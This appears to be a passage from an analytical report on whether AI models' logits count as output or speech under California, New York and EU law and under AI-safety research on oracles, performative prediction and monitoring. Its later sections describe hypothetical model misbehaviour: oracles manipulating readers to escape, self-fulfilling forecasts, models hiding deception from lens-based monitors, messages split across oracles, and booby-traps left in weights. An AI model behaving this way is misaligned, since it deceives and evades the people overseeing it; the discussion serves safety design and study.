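California and New York have passed similar laws for developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the enacted text. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

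SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), both define an AI model as a system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". The outputs don't have to be text. A saved logit can influence an environment if a person reads it and acts on it, so a model would still be an AI model under these laws even if its developer had switched off the sampling program.

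The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. A next-token distribution is a prediction in the ordinary sense. But the list is part of the Act's definition of an AI system, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. It is debatable whether a research script that runs a model and saves its logits is enough to make a system. If it is, the logits would fit the Act's idea of an output at least as well as a chatbot's reply does.

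The first version of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) came closest to dealing with logits as training material. It counted some models made by distillation as "frontier models", and defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A smaller model trained on a frontier model's stored logits could have qualified if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amended definition dropped this rule and depends on the amount of computing power used in training.

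### What the laws count as deployment

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Both exclude making it available mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate it. A laboratory therefore does not deploy its own model by running it on fixed inputs or by inviting outside auditors to read the logits.

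The original RAISE Act also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating models and for complying with the law. Microscope AI, such as reading a model's logits to learn about chemistry, would therefore probably have counted as deployment, even if the model generated no text and nobody outside the company saw the results. The evaluation exception would have covered reading the logits to find out whether the model is dangerous.

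The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. It also exempts systems and models made and used only for scientific research, and explicitly includes their output. However, "putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system for its intended purpose, so a developer that began using a model's logits in its ordinary business, for example to rank job applicants, could no longer call this testing.

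The table gives the most natural reading of each law for a frontier model that has not been released.

| What the developer does with the logits | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Original RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads them to study the model | Not deployed | Not deployed | Exempt as research or testing |
| Uses them in its own business | Not deployed | Deployed | Probably in service |
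| Shows them to an outside evaluator | Not deployed | Not deployed | Probably exempt as testing |
| Sells access to them | Deployed | Deployed | On the market |

Both states impose some duties even when a model isn't deployed. These apply to a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks every three months, unless another schedule applies. The definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, so the developer may have to consider risks from a model that nobody runs.

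Developers must also report some internal incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition doesn't mention text, so if researchers found that a model had shaped its logits to mislead them, and the other conditions held, the developer would probably have to report it.

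In these laws, "output" refers to what a model produces, while "deploy" refers mainly to who can use the model and for what purpose. A company that sold only logits would be deploying its model, even though its customers would receive no text. A laboratory that runs a model on a prepared document and saves the logits has saved the model's output without deploying it.

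## Whether reading a model's numbers counts as letting it speak

Whether a model speaks through its logits depends on which feature of speech matters. Writers on AI safety have relied on at least five tests, often without naming them: whether a person acts on the output, whether the system chose it for its effects, whether training optimised it, whether it can hold a long message, and whether the system can build on what it has already produced. A chatbot's reply can pass all five, so people rarely need to distinguish them, but a file of logits passes some and fails others.

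### Influence and aim

Under the influence test, a model speaks whenever somebody reads its output and acts on it. The test comes from research on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed that such a system is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping, and can give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. Blocking every other channel doesn't prevent this, because the answer is itself a channel. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that even an AI with no goals affects the world, because its users base decisions on its answers.

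Logits pass this test as soon as a researcher uses them, but so does a thermometer reading when someone goes to hospital because of it. We can use the test to tell when a number could do harm, but not to distinguish a speaker from an instrument.

The aim test is whether the system models the effects of its outputs and chooses them accordingly. The researcher Steven Byrnes relied on it in the comments on Evan Hubinger's 2019 post about microscope AI. Byrnes thought the important safety feature of a microscope was that the system doesn't model the downstream consequences of its outputs, which rules out manipulation and deceit. An oracle may lack this feature. If it picks whichever answer would bring the user's beliefs closest to the truth, it is choosing words for their effect on the user.

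Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he wanted from "myopia". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls a predictor myopic if it makes each prediction as good as possible and never picks an early one to make later ones easier.

A system can influence people without having any reason to aim at it. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a counterfactual oracle to work this way. Suppose the question is about a number F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle answers o. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

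R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the oracle reports what it really expects. One example is −(F − o)². Since only erased answers earn anything, the best answer is E(F | E), the value to expect if nobody reads the forecast. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because nobody sees it on the occasions that count.

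To test the design, they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When a forecast was published, the actual profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company due to earn 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero in the erased rounds but not in the public ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if its forecast were not published. For that company, a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), but the network was not rewarded for finding it.

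*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to reach the same conclusion. The state of the actual world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change that world. In a later version of the design, described in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

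### Training, capacity and feedback

Another commenter on Hubinger's post, Gurkenglas, gave a different reason for trusting microscopes. Developers have to give an oracle an incentive to produce useful answers, whereas microscopes "cannot help but understand". Olah said this matched his own view. A third commenter, Ofer, objected that developers train microscopes too, and that training a model to predict text rewards it for answering "what is the next word?". Ofer argued that a microscope differs from an oracle only in how people use it after training, so its safety still depends on the training procedure.

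The training test for this dispute is whether training optimised the quantity that people read. Byrnes thought developers should build the interface separately, so that the training objective doesn't create it. Final logits don't meet his condition, because people read the same quantity that training optimises. A middle layer's vector comes closer, because training never scores it directly and shapes it only through its effect on later layers.

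The capacity test measures how long a message can fit in an output. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers its designers believe are safe. The designers might draw up this list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

Answers that are safe on their own can be dangerous when combined. Suppose five bits is the longest message the designers trust, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the full answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, but each might supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking each answer and settling its reward before asking the next question.

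Gurkenglas would have limited the information that passes from people to the AI instead. A microscope lets more information pass from the AI to people, but developers can withhold almost all information about humans from the AI, so it can't tailor an attack to them. A language model can't have this protection, since it learns from what humans write.

Finally, the feedback test checks whether the system's outputs affect its later inputs. Byrnes (2019) calls this an "interactive environment" in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*. In his example, developers ask a model to complete "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", then train it on journal articles about whatever material it names, so its answer helps determine its next input. His definition also covers internal states, so it counts as feedback if someone inspects the system's logs and restarts it with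 different inputs because of what the logs contain, even if the system never produced any text.

### Six readings compared

The table shows how the five tests apply to a chat model trained on existing text and then on human ratings, assuming that a person reads and uses every result. The inputs are fixed except in the first row, where a program feeds each sampled token back to the model.

| Reading | Influence | Aim | Training | Capacity | Feedback |
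|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Yes | In some models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final logits | Yes | Contested | Yes | Contested | No |
| Tuned lens | Yes | Contested | Contested | Contested | No |
| Logit lens | Yes | Contested | No | Contested | No |
| Jacobian lens | Yes | Contested | Contested | Contested | No |
| One reported probability | Yes | Contested | Contested | No | No |

Some models seem to write text for its effect on the reader. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite mounting evidence of deception in current systems. They also point out that training on human ratings rewards replies for their effect on the raters.

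The final logits are a disputed case because they are the numbers that would produce a deceptive reply. If a model is about to lie, the first word of the lie already has a high score. But the lie would be meant for a user who reads text, not a researcher who reads scores. The same dispute applies to a single probability, such as the one a model gives to "Yes" when the honest answer is yes.

A model can produce manipulative words without being manipulative itself. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a language model may be predicting what another author would write, and that this author could be a malicious AI. Given the first half of a swindler's letter, a model with no aims of its own should still give the swindler's next words high scores.

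For a lens reading to be aimed at the person reading it, the model would have to shape its middle-layer activations for that person. Models can partly control their J-lens readings when a prompt asks them to, but nobody has shown them doing so unprompted. A reading could still reflect an aim directed at someone else. For example, all three lenses can show words the model is about to say, so the words of a planned lie could appear in any of them.

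Whether the tuned lens lets the model speak is contested because researchers trained the lens to match the model's output without training the model to suit the lens. The J-lens readings weren't trained directly either, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines them by their average effect on outputs that training did optimise.

Training may also lead the middle layers to represent concepts along the directions of output tokens. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda suggests that many parts of a network need to use the same direction for each concept, and that the direction of the matching output token is a natural choice. If he is right, even the logit lens isn't fully independent of training, although nobody optimised its readings directly.

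One reported probability is contested because it can mean two things. Training optimised it as the probability of the next token, but a reader may take it as the probability that a claim is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* warns that a language model's token probabilities don't mean the latter. (LawZero is the research organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors work.)

A file of logits has room for a long message, but nobody has shown that a model can write one there. Someone who reads only the top token at each position gets one word per position, each predicted from the researcher's text. A logit lens that lists ten words at each of 32 layers produces 320,000 words over 1,000 positions, as many as a very long novel. But the words come in ranked lists, most of them repetitive, and don't form sentences. A single probability is too small to hold an argument, and rounding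 it to one of 32 values would leave at most five bits.

Only the sampled text feeds back into the model, and only because the program keeps running. If the program stopped after drawing one token, no later output could build on it, so a single sampled word is much more like a single probability than like a conversation.

### The argument that logits are speech

The logits determine how likely each next token is, so anyone who counts a sampled token as speech, but not the logits, has to explain what the random draw adds. If the program always takes the top token, there is no random draw. On this view, a researcher who reads the top token from the logits has read the first token of the model's reply, and a ban on sampling makes no important difference.

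Predictions can change what they predict, so calling the numbers mere predictions doesn't help either. Researchers call this effect performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example in which one number is enough. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For a certain type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If m is the actual risk and r is the reported one, the expected squared error is m(1 − r)² + (1 − m)r², which gives these results:

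| Reported risk | Extra care | Actual risk | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

No report is correct once the hospital acts on it. The report with the smallest error is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the hospital denies the patient extra care. A predictor that searched for the most accurate report would choose 70%, and most of these patients would die.

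Checking a predictor's record may not reveal such influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of validity. One such test is calibration, which requires that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The paper points out that these tests only compare predictions with outcomes, so they can't detect whether the predictor helped cause the outcomes.

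Hubinger and colleagues explain how a language model might start to do this. Its training text never responded to its predictions, so training gave it no reason either to account for its own influence or to ignore it. When asked about the future, it might search for a prediction that would come true because people read it. For example, if investors trade on its forecast that a share will fall, their selling makes the share fall. Even a myopic model would favour outcomes that are easy to predict, which could be bad, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People would probably refuse to act on a forecast that looked terrible, but their refusal would only steer the model towards predictable futures that look good to them.

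Byrnes describes how manipulation could arise by mistake. In his solar cell example, the model is choosing between "pyrite" and "hematite", and it can predict that papers on its answer will follow. Suppose papers on pyrite tend to be confusing and hard to predict. The model should then assign a high probability to confusing papers if it outputs "pyrite". But it might make the inference backwards, treating confusing papers as unlikely and lowering the probability of "pyrite" as a result. Its answer would then depend partly on how predictable the following text is.

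### Replies to that argument

The point about the random draw is correct, but it only covers one token. The rest of a reply depends on choices the model hasn't made yet, and it never makes them if researchers keep its inputs fixed. The logits are speech in the sense that the first word of a letter is, so a researcher who reads only the logits hasn't read the whole reply.

A commenter called interstice raised a stronger objection to the claim that predictors learn to manipulate, in a comment under Byrnes's post. Byrnes had imagined a model predicting "Help I'm trapped in a GPU!" so that someone would give it an easy string of zeros to predict next. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights according to the error on the current prediction. The cry for help would itself be a bad prediction, so training would discourage it even if it made later predictions easier. Similarly,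 Hudson says that gradient descent wouldn't settle on 70% in the hospital example, and that the predictions would keep moving back and forth across the threshold.

Byrnes replied that he wasn't assuming any reward for manipulation. Training rewards a model for finding patterns and for considering the wider context of a text, and he thought manipulation could be a side effect of those habits. He accepted that the pyrite reasoning is illogical but noted that people make the same mistake all the time. He didn't know whether it happens in transformers and invited others to test it.

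Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to exploit its influence without gradients that reward it:

- the model searches for the prediction with the best expected score;
- something other than gradient descent selects models, such as competition between companies;
- the model learned from historical data but now works where its predictions have effects;
- developers train it by a method that doesn't use gradients.

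Fixed inputs don't rule out any of these, because the influence passes through the reader rather than the next input. Hudson's remedy is to score at least two predictors against each other. If one makes the outcome more predictable, the others benefit equally, so it gains nothing. In a toy environment, this kind of training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

A laboratory can also reduce the risk of self-fulfilling predictions through its choice of texts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking only about the past, because a model that treats events as past also treats them as unchangeable. They recommend this cautiously, since a model might still treat its own existence as fixed and predict a past that leads to it. For ordinary prepared documents, such as old textbooks, this risk seems remote.

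### The argument that logits are not speech

A speaker normally chooses what to say next, but in the fixed-input set-up the researcher writes every word the model reads, and the model gets no information about the effect of its predictions. Those predictions don't build up into a message from one pass to the next, and nobody needs to reward the model for its effect on a reader. Next-token training resembles a counterfactual oracle whose every answer is erased, because it compares each prediction with an already finished text. In an earlier post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes himself proposed that systems trained this way could, under certain constraints, become "safe, unambitious" oracles.

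Bengio and colleagues give the most developed version of this argument. They propose a system called Scientist AI, whose central part, the Predictor, only estimates the probability that a statement is true. They call the Predictor "disinterested", meaning it has no stake in the effects of its predictions. To make it so, they require training to be consequence-invariant, which means that no training signal may depend on what happens after someone uses a prediction. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing its own answer if asked, but separate code that people can audit makes any decision based on those effects.

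Several forecasts might each come true if published, so something has to choose which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the separate code, which must follow explicit, audited criteria. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a rule that leaves no discretion in the choice.

They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

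P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. R_shell should be tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors, because very few Predictors would make exactly those errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should also be small because training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, but they haven't measured either quantity in a real system.

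### What can undo the protection

The laboratory's model is probably not disinterested. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor on data that separates established facts from records of who said what, so that it treats human goals as something to explain rather than imitate. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including the goals expressed in it. If developers then trained it on human ratings, they also rewarded it for its effect on readers. Fixing the model's inputs doesn't remove what it learned this way, so the claim that nothing rewards influence is much more convincing for a model trained only on existing text.

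Using lens readings in training would also change the table. If developers penalised a model whenever "deceive" appeared in the logit lens's top ten, the lens would pass the training test, because training would be optimising the reading itself. The model might learn to deceive less, or to represent deception in a form that the lens doesn't show. Olah and his co-authors, whom evhub quotes, warned that this kind of training may lead to "the model fooling us". Researchers avoid this problem if they never use the lens in training.

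Developers can introduce the same pressure without computing a gradient, for example by training 20 versions of a model and keeping the one with the most reassuring lens readings. Bengio and colleagues prohibit a similar practice, choosing between saved versions of the Predictor based on their errors after deployment. They allow the choice to depend only on measurements from the fixed training data.

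A researcher who sees "fraud" in a reading and chooses a document about fraud to run next has let the model influence its own input. If the researcher picks from 1,024 documents, each choice passes on at most ten bits, far less than the model's text would if it were fed back. This feedback is also much less dangerous if the model keeps no memory between passes, although the new document can still show what the researcher found interesting. To prevent the feedback, the laboratory would have to fix the whole list of documents before reading any results.

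Hubinger and colleagues warn that when a model's output is fed back to it, a more agentic model could choose early predictions to make later ones easier. Separate passes also carry some risk, since a model that worked out the same plan every time could in principle contribute part of a message in each, like Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles. But current models show little sign of planning that far ahead.

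Byrnes also half-jokingly suggested training a model in a sealed underground bunker and examining it only after cutting the power. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious system might have left "manipulative booby-traps" for whoever inspected it. The model would have stored these messages in its weights during training, so a ban on feedback during the inspection would come too late to prevent them. This remains hypothetical, and an ordinary training objective gives a model no evident reason to leave such messages.

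### Persuasion, dangerous knowledge and action

A laboratory can decide which readings to allow by asking which harm it wants to prevent, without first settling what "speaking" means, because how much each of the five tests matters depends on the harm.

The risk that the model will talk someone into something depends mostly on capacity and feedback. A persuasive argument usually takes many words, and a single probability has no room for them. A skilled manipulator also adjusts the argument to the listener's replies, which fixed inputs prevent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* traces self-fulfilling answers to an oracle's freedom in how to phrase them, and showing the reader only a number removes that freedom. The model could still mislead with the number itself, and the protection against persuasion is lost if someone uses the saved data to generate sentences, for example with a decoder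 that describes activations.

An honest answer from a model with no aims can still be harmful if it conveys dangerous knowledge. LawZero gives the example of a user who writes out a recipe and asks whether it would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor's answer would add only one number to the recipe, a 55% probability that it would produce that much. The system withholds that number because it estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would lead to harm.

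Limits on message length give little protection here, since the reader's question can supply most of the content. A person with 1,024 possible recipes needs only ten bits to learn which one the model ranks as most likely to work. Neither a ban on generated text nor a guarantee that the model is disinterested would stop this. The laboratory would have to restrict the questions and control who sees the answers.

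Logits affect the world only through the people or programs that use them. If a trading program buys shares whenever a certain probability passes 60%, the model's output leads directly to a purchase without anyone reading it. Bengio and colleagues want to use their Predictor in a similar way, as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Even one estimate of the risk that is too low could let a dangerous action through, so the guardrail's builders would have to treat its output as a decision.
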